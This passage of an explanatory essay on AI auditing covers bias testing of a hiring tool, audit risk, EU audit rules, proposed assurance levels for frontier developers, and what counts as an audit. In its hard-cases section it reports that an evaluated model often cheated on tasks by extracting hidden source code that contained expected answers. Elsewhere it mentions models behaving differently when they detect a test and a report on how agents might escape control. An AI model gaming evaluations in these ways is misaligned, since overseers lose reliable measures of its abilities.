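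Outputs also don't reveal why developers made their choices. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" in one part of its news feed algorithm. The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have asked someone to justify the fivefold weight, but would have had a harder time discovering it from the posts in people's feeds.

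### Testing the controls and repeating the tests

The fieldwork begins with the vendor's internal controls, the procedures it uses to keep its work within its rules. The vendor submits test records for twelve updates made during the year, all of which passed. The auditor also asks for the server logs and finds fourteen releases. An engineer explains that two were urgent fixes released over a weekend without tests. The twelve records were accurate, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the problem, and the auditor needed a list of releases that didn't come from the people who ran the tests.

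She also asks the manager accountable for bias whether he has ever stopped a release. He hasn't, but he shows her an email from June in which he delayed one for a week, which is reasonable evidence that his power is real.

Then she repeats some of the vendor's tests. She watches an engineer run the accuracy test again on the same 1,000 applications, and the tool again gets 870 right. This shows that the vendor didn't invent the figure or mix up its versions, although the labels could still be wrong. To check the labels, she asks a second recruiter to judge some of the 400 applications that the vendor's recruiter reread during the data check, without seeing the first recruiter's verdicts. If the two often disagree, the vendor's estimate that 3% of labels are wrong is not very reliable.

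The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its standard *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all of the items. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the vendor might choose its tidiest records.

The problem is in the four-fifths test. The vendor had counted the top 200 of 1,000 applicants as selected. That group included 128 of the 600 men and 72 of the 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.84. The calculation is correct, but customers' records show that they usually interview about 100 applicants. At that cut-off the ratio is 0.77, which is below the test's threshold of 0.8.

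Benbouzid and colleagues use the term "compliance testing" for checks like these, which compare what a company specified with what it did. They warn that this testing can't reveal problems the company never thought of, so auditors should also invent their own tests. In their machine-part trial, engineers chose from a list of settings that the software had ranked from best to worst. The auditors suggested shuffling the list to find out whether the engineers were using their judgement or just picking the top one.

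The same experiment would work well on recruiters. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the selection rates, since being on page one may be the outcome that matters. But two auditors may invent different custom tests, which makes it hard for the employer to compare their reports on two tools.

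### When the numbers don't settle the question

A ratio of 0.77 is below 0.8, but with only 34 women among the 100 people selected, it could easily be due to chance. The auditor's conclusion should depend on her starting assumption. Cen and Alur explain this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to abandon a starting assumption.

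She could presume that the tool complies and fail it only on strong evidence that it doesn't. At the usual 5% level, and using a standard approximation, the tool would then fail only if 27 or fewer of the 100 people selected were women, a ratio of 0.55 or lower. Or she could presume that the tool doesn't comply and pass it only on strong evidence that it does. It would then pass only if 43 or more were women, a ratio of 1.13 or higher. If between 28 and 42 were women, the tool would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

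More data would help, but if the selection rates stayed at 11% and 8.5%, the auditor would need roughly 90,000 applicants to show at the 5% significance level that the true ratio was below 0.8.

The presumption also affects how much data the vendor provides. Cen and Alur point out that a company presumed to comply has a reason to provide as little as it can, because a small sample will seldom prove a violation, whereas a company that has to prove its compliance has a reason to provide more. They criticise New York City's rules for requiring statistically significant audits without saying which presumption applies.

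An auditor who runs many tests must also watch for false alarms. If a tool complies on twenty points and she tests each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

The engineers didn't have to deal with any of this, because they were only deciding whether they were happy with the tool. The auditor's contract puts the burden of proof on the vendor, so she concludes that the tool has not met the criterion on selection rates. She should say in the report that an auditor who presumed the tool met the criterion unless shown otherwise would have passed it.

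### Reporting and follow-up

According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a public audit report should state at least the overall outcome, the auditor's formal opinion and whether the system met each criterion. The auditee may read a draft to correct factual errors. The report on the ranking tool would record that the vendor met the criteria on the accountable manager and unreadable applications, but not those on selection rates and testing every update.

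An employer can do more with this than with a score of 87%. It could interview 200 people instead of 100, or wait for version 4.4. It could also require in the contract that the vendor test urgent fixes before releasing them.

AI auditors don't yet have an agreed set of verdicts like those in financial auditing, where each type of opinion has a fixed meaning. One firm may give a "pass with recommendations" to a system that another would fail. BABL AI's staff also worry about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. For example, the vendor of the ranking tool could pay a second firm to apply the more favorable presumption, and show the employer only that report. BABL AI's staff acknowledge that opinion shopping makes strict independence rules a business risk for a firm like theirs.

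Follow-up is easy to neglect. Benbouzid and colleagues want the auditor to decide what will trigger the next audit, such as a fixed date, a build-up of complaints or a move into a new social setting, and to make sure that the company has acted on the recommendations by then. They also suggest building some tests into the system so that it records its own results between audits. The ranking tool, for example, could log the selection ratio for every 1,000 applicants. The vendor's engineers would have retested the tool without an audit, but nobody outside the company would have known if they had stopped or if no one had acted on a bad result.

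### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can follow all of these steps and still deserve different amounts of trust. Accountants therefore agree on a level of assurance in advance. In reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the auditee's statements are right. In limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that she found nothing to suggest the statements are wrong.

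Suppose the vendor claims to test every update. For limited assurance, the auditor might read the vendor's policy, interview two engineers and look through the twelve test records. She would then truthfully report that nothing had come to her attention to contradict the claim. For reasonable assurance, she would need evidence such as the server logs, where she found the two untested releases. An employer who skims the two reports might not notice the difference in wording, even though only the work for reasonable assurance would reveal the untested releases.

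Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, auditors obtain it by reducing audit risk "to an appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a serious error or fraud.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors divide audit risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that something is seriously wrong before anyone has tried to catch it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it as well. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives the usual formula:

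Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can't change how risky the tool is or how good the vendor's controls are. She can only estimate both and then adjust the amount of her own work. Say she is willing to accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 80%, because hiring tools often learn from biased decisions, and control risk at 50%, because the vendor has sensible rules but sometimes ignores them. Detection risk can then be at most

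0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

Suppose 80 of 100 such tools start out with a serious problem. The vendors' controls catch half of these, which leaves 40. The auditor has to find 35 of the 40 so that only five go undetected.

She can use the 12.5% detection risk to work out how many applications to check. Suppose she is testing the criterion that applications the tool can't read must go to a human, and she wants to notice if this fails to happen at least 5% of the time. If it does, each application she picks at random has at most a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that 41 applications all look fine is then at most 0.95^41, or about 12.2%, so checking 41 is enough. If she didn't trust the vendor's controls at all and set control risk at 100%, detection risk could be only 6.25%, and she would need to check 55. PCAOB states the general rule that the higher the risk that the accounts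 are wrong, the lower detection risk has to be.

The 5% understates an employer's risk that a favourable report is wrong. If the auditor raises no false alarms, she approves the 60 sound tools and the five bad ones she missed, so five of her 65 favourable reports, or nearly 8%, are wrong.

A more serious objection to multiplying the risks is that it treats them as independent. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that many critics think they are not, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate. A careless vendor, for example, is likely to have both a worse tool and worse controls. If half of all vendors are careful, with an inherent risk of 60% and a control risk of 20%, and the other half are careless, with risks of 100% and 80%, the averages are still 80% and 50%. But problems now occur and get past the controls in 46% of cases instead of 40%, and an auditor who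 aimed for an audit risk of 5% ends up with nearly 6%.

The formula is also harder to use for AI than for financial accounts. Financial auditors have seen many sets of accounts and have some idea of how often they are wrong. Benbouzid and colleagues found a comparable record of past failures difficult to obtain for machine learning, so they used an EU questionnaire instead. The 80% for the ranking tool is little more than an educated guess, and dividing by it gives 12.5%, which looks much more exact than it is.

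Detection risk also depends on more than sample size. If the auditor compares only men and women, she will miss discrimination against disabled applicants however many records she reads. A larger sample also won't help if the tool behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The vendor may retrain its tool the week after the audit, whereas a company's accounts for last year don't change. The formula is therefore more useful as a reminder of what to consider than as a way to calculate how reliable an AI audit is.

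### How the EU uses the three risks

EU law already requires audits built around these three risks, though not for hiring tools. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must do the work. They must reach a reasonable level of assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute".

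Before testing anything, the auditor must analyse inherent, control and detection risks for each of the platform's obligations, and update the analysis if new evidence changes it. The regulation doesn't require her to put numbers on the risks or multiply them. For a video platform's duty to protect children's privacy and safety, for example, inherent risk is high if many of the users are children. Control risk depends on whether the platform checks users' ages and whether the checks work. If the checks are weak, the auditor must lower detection risk by combining several methods, such as reading system logs and running tests in a simulated environment.

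The platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, staff, premises and algorithms, and must not influence her choice of methods. She must always test the internal controls and analyse compliance with each obligation. She has to test the service itself only if she has reasonable doubts or considers it necessary, although the regulation's introductory notes say that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests. If she uses a sample, she must justify its size in the report and consider groups such as minors separately where they are relevant. Each audit must also begin where the last one ended, so that no part of the year goes unexamined, whereas a benchmark test covers one day.

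For every obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. "Negative" means it did not comply. The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale, and a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. A platform that met 39 of 40 obligations would get the same overall opinion as one that met none, so readers need the individual conclusions to tell them apart. If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance either way, she has to explain why. The platform must publish the report three months after the audit, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

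The weakest part of this arrangement is probably the criteria, which the auditor bases on the benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is too lax, the European Commission expects a conclusion of "positive with comments". A vendor that sets itself a lenient threshold benefits in the same way, although here the auditor can at least say in the report that the threshold is too low.

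### Auditing the companies behind the most capable models

In the most ambitious plan for AI audits, proposed in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, independent auditors would verify frontier AI developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage, the lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute, to promote such audits. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business if the plan succeeded.

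Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still give a false impression of the risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine a company's well-behaved public model while its staff use a riskier one internally. The company may change the instructions, filters or tools around a model after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. The public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

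The argument also applies to the ranking tool, because the auditor discovered its untested releases only by looking beyond the model. But examining a whole company takes much more work than testing a model, and the results are harder to summarize. An auditor might find excellent security, mediocre testing and a culture in which junior staff are afraid to object. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no standard way to combine such findings into an overall assessment, and they call for research on it.

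Four proposed AI Assurance Levels are meant to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level is defined largely by what the auditors still have to take on trust. Unlike audit risk, the levels don't come with a probability.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
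| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
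| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors might report that they spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is worded like limited assurance and has the same weakness, because a more skilful tester might have got the system to help. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and could notice if it had reported only the favourable ones. They would probably still miss a model trained in secret. Level 3 auditors should detect such a model by accounting for the company's use of computing power. Level 4 is meant for cases where auditors must assume that a well-funded company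 or government is trying to fool them, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares it to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work among the first level 1 audits. They also concede that some standards in other fields would not treat work at this level as an audit. The objection is fair, because auditors who accept most of what a company tells them are not gathering evidence very systematically.

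They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute didn't intend to become an auditor but had pilot audits planned.

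Each level combines features that can vary separately, such as the length of an audit, the depth of access and the auditors' independence. A two-week audit with complete access to a company's models and staff wouldn't fit any of the four levels. The lists of what auditors take on trust are more flexible, and an auditor of almost any system could include one. For example, the report on the ranking tool could state that the auditor assumed the server logs were complete.

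If the tool uses a large language model from another company, the report would need a further assumption. The vendor's auditor can test how the tool ranks applicants but can't inspect how the other company trained its model or find out whether that company will change the model next month. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on a frontier model can be fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model too.

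## Whether a practice can be an audit when nobody calls it one

Suppose the vendor never hires an outside auditor. Its staff test every update of the ranking tool against a written threshold, keep the records and send the head of product a report on whether the update passed. They call this release testing. People give three main answers to whether it is also an audit, largely because they use the word for different purposes.

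### The functional answer

On the functional answer, a practice is an audit because of what people do in it. The argument has three premises:

1. What people do determines what kind of activity it is, whatever they call it.
2. In an audit, people gather evidence systematically, compare it with stated criteria and report a conclusion.
3. People sometimes do exactly this in routine checks.

It follows that some routine checks are audits, including the vendor's release testing.

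We classify most activities by what people do, whatever they call it. A landlord who calls the rent a "membership fee" is still charging rent. Many AI researchers use "audit" similarly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "data audits" for the analysis of training data, and Li and colleagues called the checks on their own benchmark work a "self-audit". *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes AI auditing as repeatedly testing an algorithm with inputs and observing the outputs to understand its behaviour and possible effects. This description doesn't mention criteria or a conclusion, so an engineer who repeatedly tests the ranking tool with unusual CVs to see how it behaves would be auditing it.

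The main objection to the functional answer is that it counts too many activities as audits. Whenever a programmer at the vendor changes code, a script might run two thousand tests, compare each output with the expected one and print "pass" or "fail". That involves evidence, criteria and a reported conclusion. If each run is an audit, the vendor carries out hundreds of audits a week, and an employer learns nothing from hearing that the vendor audits its tool.

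A defender can reply that an examination starts only when a person asks whether, say, the vendor has kept its rule about holding back failed updates, and goes through the test results to find out. On this view, running the script isn't an audit, but the two-page report still counts as one. The standard is still low enough that most competent engineering teams could meet it. But a broad word can be useful. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and lorries, and people who need to know which one is coming ask. "Audit" is more of a problem because an employer who hears it may not ask what kind of examination was done.

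### The attestation answer

The attestation answer starts from that employer:

1. Outsiders who can't repeat an examination need to know whether they may rely on its conclusion.
2. People use the word "audit" to tell them that they may.
3. Outsiders have good reason to rely on a conclusion only if the examiner was independent of the auditee and reported it to them.

So only independent, reported work should be called an audit. The vendor's release testing isn't an audit, however careful it is. Carrier and Brown, who want to capitalize "Audit" when it refers to a genuine one, hold the strictest version of this view. They complain that people in AI ethics confused the public and the owners of algorithms by taking over terms with an established meaning in finance.

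The strongest objection is that this confuses being an audit with deserving trust. Arthur Andersen's work gave investors no good reason to rely on Enron's accounts, but it was still an audit. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a possible recent example. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security reports and certificates and sending its customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. The case is about computer security, not AI systems, but if the accusation is true, hundreds of companies may hold third-party reports that nobody should rely on.

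A defender could reply that an audit is like a promise. A broken promise is still a promise, because the speaker invited somebody to count on it. Similarly, an audit is an examination whose conclusion outsiders are invited to count on, and it is still an audit if whoever conducts it does it too badly to justify the invitation. This reply works, but it makes the label part of what an audit is. If the vendor's staff never invite outsiders to rely on their release testing, it can't be an audit, however well they do it. The label wouldn't have to be the word "audit", since a laboratory that sends customers an "independent assessment report" has made the same invitation.

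The reply doesn't help with hospital teams and internal auditors, who use the word "audit" for work that outsiders seldom see. Either these two large groups of professionals are misusing the word, or the attestation answer applies only when a company is selling something to strangers. The second is more believable, but it makes the attestation answer a rule for using the word in brochures and contracts rather than a definition of audits.

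### The spectrum answer

Bogen recalled in a 2025 talk that "what's an audit?" was one of the first questions people asked her when she set up CDT's governance lab. She wished she could say that auditing means independent verification of specific facts, but people use the word for many other things.

The spectrum answer starts from the premise that checks differ in their goals and in their breadth and independence, the two scales in CDT's scheme. These features largely determine what a check can establish. Someone who knows them learns nothing more from whether the check is called an audit, so on this view people should ask about the features instead of arguing over the word. Bogen doesn't go quite this far. She advises people to start with a clear goal when they define an audit, so she still expects them to define it.

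She has a good reason to distrust labels. Her team feared that policymakers would assume technical or independent checks were better and leave the rest voluntary. She thinks the audits under New York City's hiring law, for example, are excellent for comparing tools but poor at discovering new forms of discrimination. An employer who insisted on the check that most resembled an audit could easily choose the wrong one.

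But a judge deciding whether a vendor broke a law requiring an audit needs a yes or no answer rather than a rating on a scale, which is why California's legislators wrote a definition into their statute. The categories on a scale can also hide important differences. Bogen's "moderate independence" can include both a company's own risk team and an outside firm that has accepted limits on what it may share, and an employer might trust one and not the other.

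One reply is that people can set thresholds on the scales without using the word "audit". The employer's contract could require an examiner who hasn't worked for the vendor in the past year, who tests selection rates at the employer's own cut-off and who may send the employer her full report. In practice the lawyers would want a short name for this list of requirements, and they would probably choose "audit". That does little harm if the list is attached, since Michael Power's complaint was about people who use the word without one.

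### Five hard cases

The three answers give similar results for a full audit but different results for the cases below, two of which are invented and three real.

The first is a developer's own benchmark run. The vendor's engineers tell the product manager that the ranking tool scored 87%. If he had already set a pass mark, they have compared evidence with a criterion and reported the result, so this is a small audit on the functional answer. If he hadn't, they have only measured the tool's performance, though their work might be identical. On the attestation answer it isn't an audit either way, because they were testing their own tool.

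Next, suppose the vendor has a compliance team that played no part in collecting the training data. The team's written rule is that no more than 1% of labels may be wrong. A recruiter on the team checks a random sample of 400 applications and finds 3% wrong, which exceeds the limit by more than the margin of error. The team reports a failure to the board, which delays the release. Everyone involved calls this a data review, but it meets all five conditions, at least if independence means having no responsibility for the work under examination. It isn't a full audit, because the team works for the vendor. But internal auditors also work for the organization they examine, so it is hard to deny that this is an audit while still calling their work auditing.

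Outside researchers sometimes test a company's product without its permission. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) gives the example of Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who found racial and gender bias in Amazon's Rekognition software. Researchers like these are more independent than any auditor the company could hire, and they publish their results. But they may lack stated criteria unless they say how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable. The company's consent isn't one of the five conditions, so their work can still be an audit without it. However, they can't read internal records, and Raji warned that auditors without access to the code risk breaking computer access laws.

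The fourth case is an outside evaluator whose report needs the company's approval. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without safety restrictions and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement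 in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

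In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a decision to release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI didn't let it train GPT-4 further for particular tasks, and it never saw the version that went on sale.

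METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. Any participant could also have left silently before approving its information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

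The last case is a commercial audit whose client helped to choose the scope. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined HireVue's hiring software in April and May 2020, and its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) openly states the audit's limits. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use for the audit, and HireVue chose ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, which scored candidates on video answers and games. ORCAA describes the audit as "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documents, asked staff, a customer and groups representing candidates what could go wrong, and agreed a list of remedies with the company. It included the four-fifths rule but pointed out that few other firm rules about fairness exist. HireVue had been testing for adverse impact before the audit began, and ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which remedies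 the company had carried out.

The conversation did uncover a problem with how HireVue handled the roughly 5% of videos it sent to human reviewers because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, and that very short answers such as "I don't know" were a major cause. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap but also meant that human reviewers saw fewer of these candidates.

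| Case | Stated criteria | Systematic evidence | Competent examiner | Independence | Documented conclusion and reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's benchmark run | Only with a pass mark set beforehand | Yes | In testing, perhaps not in recruitment | No | Yes, if the engineers write it down for the manager |
| Data check by a separate internal team | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the work, not from the employer | Yes, for the board |
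| Outsiders testing without permission | Only if they state a standard | Yes, but from outputs alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who reads it |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, OpenAI's own threshold | Partly, because of the cheating | Yes | Partly, since OpenAI could block some conclusions | Published, with a warning about how far to rely on it |
| ORCAA on HireVue | The four-fifths rule, otherwise people's concerns | Partly, mostly interviews and documents | Yes, except in cybersecurity | Partly, as HireVue was the client | Yes, published |

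None of the five practices is a full audit. If the definition of an audit leaves the degree of independence open, the internal team's data check is clearly an audit, although nobody called it one. The benchmark run with a pass mark set beforehand also qualifies, but only barely. The outsiders' test becomes an audit when they state a standard.

Judged by their criteria, METR's work has a better claim to be called an audit than ORCAA's, although only ORCAA calls its work an audit. METR compared its evidence with a written threshold, but declined to claim much for the result. ORCAA had one firm rule and a list of concerns. Brundage and colleagues count a different METR review among the first level 1 audits.

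### How practitioners describe their work

Several recent studies have interviewed people in companies who do audit-like work under another name, but none of them measured how common such work is.

The most direct evidence is a footnote in *WeAudit*. Deng and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners who had asked people outside their teams to look for harmful behaviour in generative AI products, and later interviewed ten about a new tool for this work. According to the footnote, the practitioners described the activity differently depending on where they worked, and some used terms like "red-teaming", but the researchers called all of it auditing.

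*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) also treats red-teaming as a form of auditing. The researchers held 15 consultations with three practitioners, and later interviewed four about a system in which AI agents help people test a shopping assistant. Besides a list of successful attacks, the four wanted to know how much of the system the testers had covered, how each finding came about and whether an attack still worked after a fix. An auditor would call this systematic evidence and follow-up, so the practitioners seem to want some of what an audit provides, whatever they call it.

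The other studies are less helpful because the researchers chose the vocabulary before the interviews began. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) drew on interviews with 22 practitioners, and the questions were built around datasets and articles on red-teaming that the participants had already published, so they were always going to describe their work as red-teaming. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) drew on 35 interviews, and its list of questions starts with how the participant got involved in auditing. Someone who checks AI systems every day but has never thought of it as auditing would be unlikely to end up in that sample.

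For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and car-making. The interviews, held in March and April 2026, covered how the practitioners' organisations decide how far to trust generative AI. The researchers sorted the answers under eight headings, including "assurance mechanisms", "data trustworthiness" and "traceability and comprehensibility". None of the headings is "audit". That fits the idea that much checking goes on under other names, but it is weak evidence about the words the practitioners used, because the researchers wrote the headings.

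There is better evidence that people call work an audit when it falls short of one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the AI model to the system around it. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The reviewers concluded that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". But they used a demanding yardstick from the aerospace industry, and nearly two-thirds of the documents only propose a method, so there may not have been an auditor to name. The review also couldn't have found audits that go by another name, because it left out evaluations that never mentioned auditing.

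### Asking fifty firms whether they audit

The definition of an audit can greatly change how many firms are counted as doing one. In a hypothetical survey of 50 firms that sell AI tools, all 50 test their tools before release, 12 also have a separate internal team review them, and 4 of those 12 also hire outside reviewers. The share of firms that audit their tools is 100% if testing counts, 24% if an audit requires a separate team, and 8% if it requires outsiders.

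| What counts as an audit | Firms that audit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any testing | 50 | 100% |
| Review by a separate team | 12 | 24% |
| Examination by outsiders | 4 | 8% |

A trade association could report that every firm audits its AI, and a campaign group could use the same survey answers to report that 92% don't. Neither figure counts audits by function, because the survey didn't ask how many firms set a pass mark before they test.

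The result is even harder to interpret if the survey question is just "Do you audit your AI systems?" and each firm decides what that means. Suppose 20 firms count any testing as an audit, 20 count only checks by a separate team, and 10 count only checks by outsiders, and that a firm's definition is unrelated to what it does. All of the first 20 will say yes, along with about 5 of the next 20 and perhaps 1 of the last 10. That makes 26 of the 50 firms, or roughly half, which isn't the right answer under any of the three definitions.

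Suppose that a year later, after some publicity about audit standards, ten of the firms that used to count any testing as an audit decide that only checks by outsiders count. About 16 firms now say they audit their tools. The share saying so has fallen from a half to a third, although every firm checks its tools exactly as before.

Anyone who wants to know what organisations do should therefore ask about the work and leave the word until the end. An employer could put these questions to a vendor:

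- What did you compare the system with, and had you written that down before you saw the results?
- How did you choose which records, versions and groups of people to look at?
- Who did the checking, what did they know about the subject, and had they helped to build the system?
- Who received the conclusion, and can we read it?
- When did a system last fail a check, and what did you do about it?

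The last question is probably the most revealing. A vendor that has never failed anything may have excellent tools or very easy tests. Asking about red-teaming, validation and release reviews by name also helps, because the people who do them may honestly say that the company has never had an audit.

### Denying the label and granting it too easily

People can fail to call work an audit when it functions as one, or wrongly call it an audit when it doesn't.

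An employer that looks only for the word "audit" may reject a vendor whose compliance team has stopped a release, and a regulator that does the same may order a company to set up a new audit that repeats what an existing team already does. Companies sometimes have reasons to avoid the word. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared an auditor would find a problem the company couldn't fix. The company could then no longer claim that it hadn't known. A cautious lawyer might well prefer to call the same check a "quality review".

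Calling something an audit when it isn't one is common in marketing, or at least auditors often complain about it. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that plenty of people were "willing to call something an audit, make a nice looking website" and collect the money. Chowdhury had turned down audits when the company being audited insisted on reviewing them before publication.

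The best-known dispute is about how HireVue used ORCAA's report. In a press release, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and named the kind of assessment that ORCAA had examined. But HireVue called that kind of assessment "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, said HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

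HireVue replied that it had published the full report, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take. This is a fair defence against the charge of hiding something, but an employer who read only the press release could still have thought the finding covered HireVue's other products. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also rejected the accusation but agreed with his critics that "algorithmic audit" needs a standard meaning.

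When outsiders will rely on the word "audit", using it too loosely is usually a worse mistake than using it too strictly. A vendor that doesn't get credit for good internal work can show its records. But if an employer trusts an empty audit, most of the harm falls on job applicants, who never saw the report and can't correct anything. It therefore makes sense to be strict about the word in advertisements, contracts and laws. Inside a company, the greater risk is overlooking checks that go by another name, so a manager who wants to know what checks already exist should count everything that does the job of an audit.

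The vendor can describe its internal work honestly and still benefit from it. Its brochure could state that its own compliance team checked a random sample of 400 training records, found errors in 3% of them against a limit of 1%, and delayed the release until the engineers had corrected the data. An employer would learn more from that than from the words "independently audited".

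## How laws define an AI audit

Three new US state laws deal with AI audits or assessments, but none of them defines the word "audit". California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts certain AI audits in the state to register with it first, starting on 1 January 2029. On the same day he signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which creates a category of specialist AI assessors, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois had gone further in July by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act already required audits of particular products, but AB 1405 regulates the auditors, whatever kind of AI they examine.

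### California's "covered AI audit"

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the act's final text, its earlier drafts and the legislature's analyses. The act regulates the "covered AI audit", which it defines as an audit whose purpose is to assess "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model". Those controls, processes or systems must also be necessary for complying with state law.

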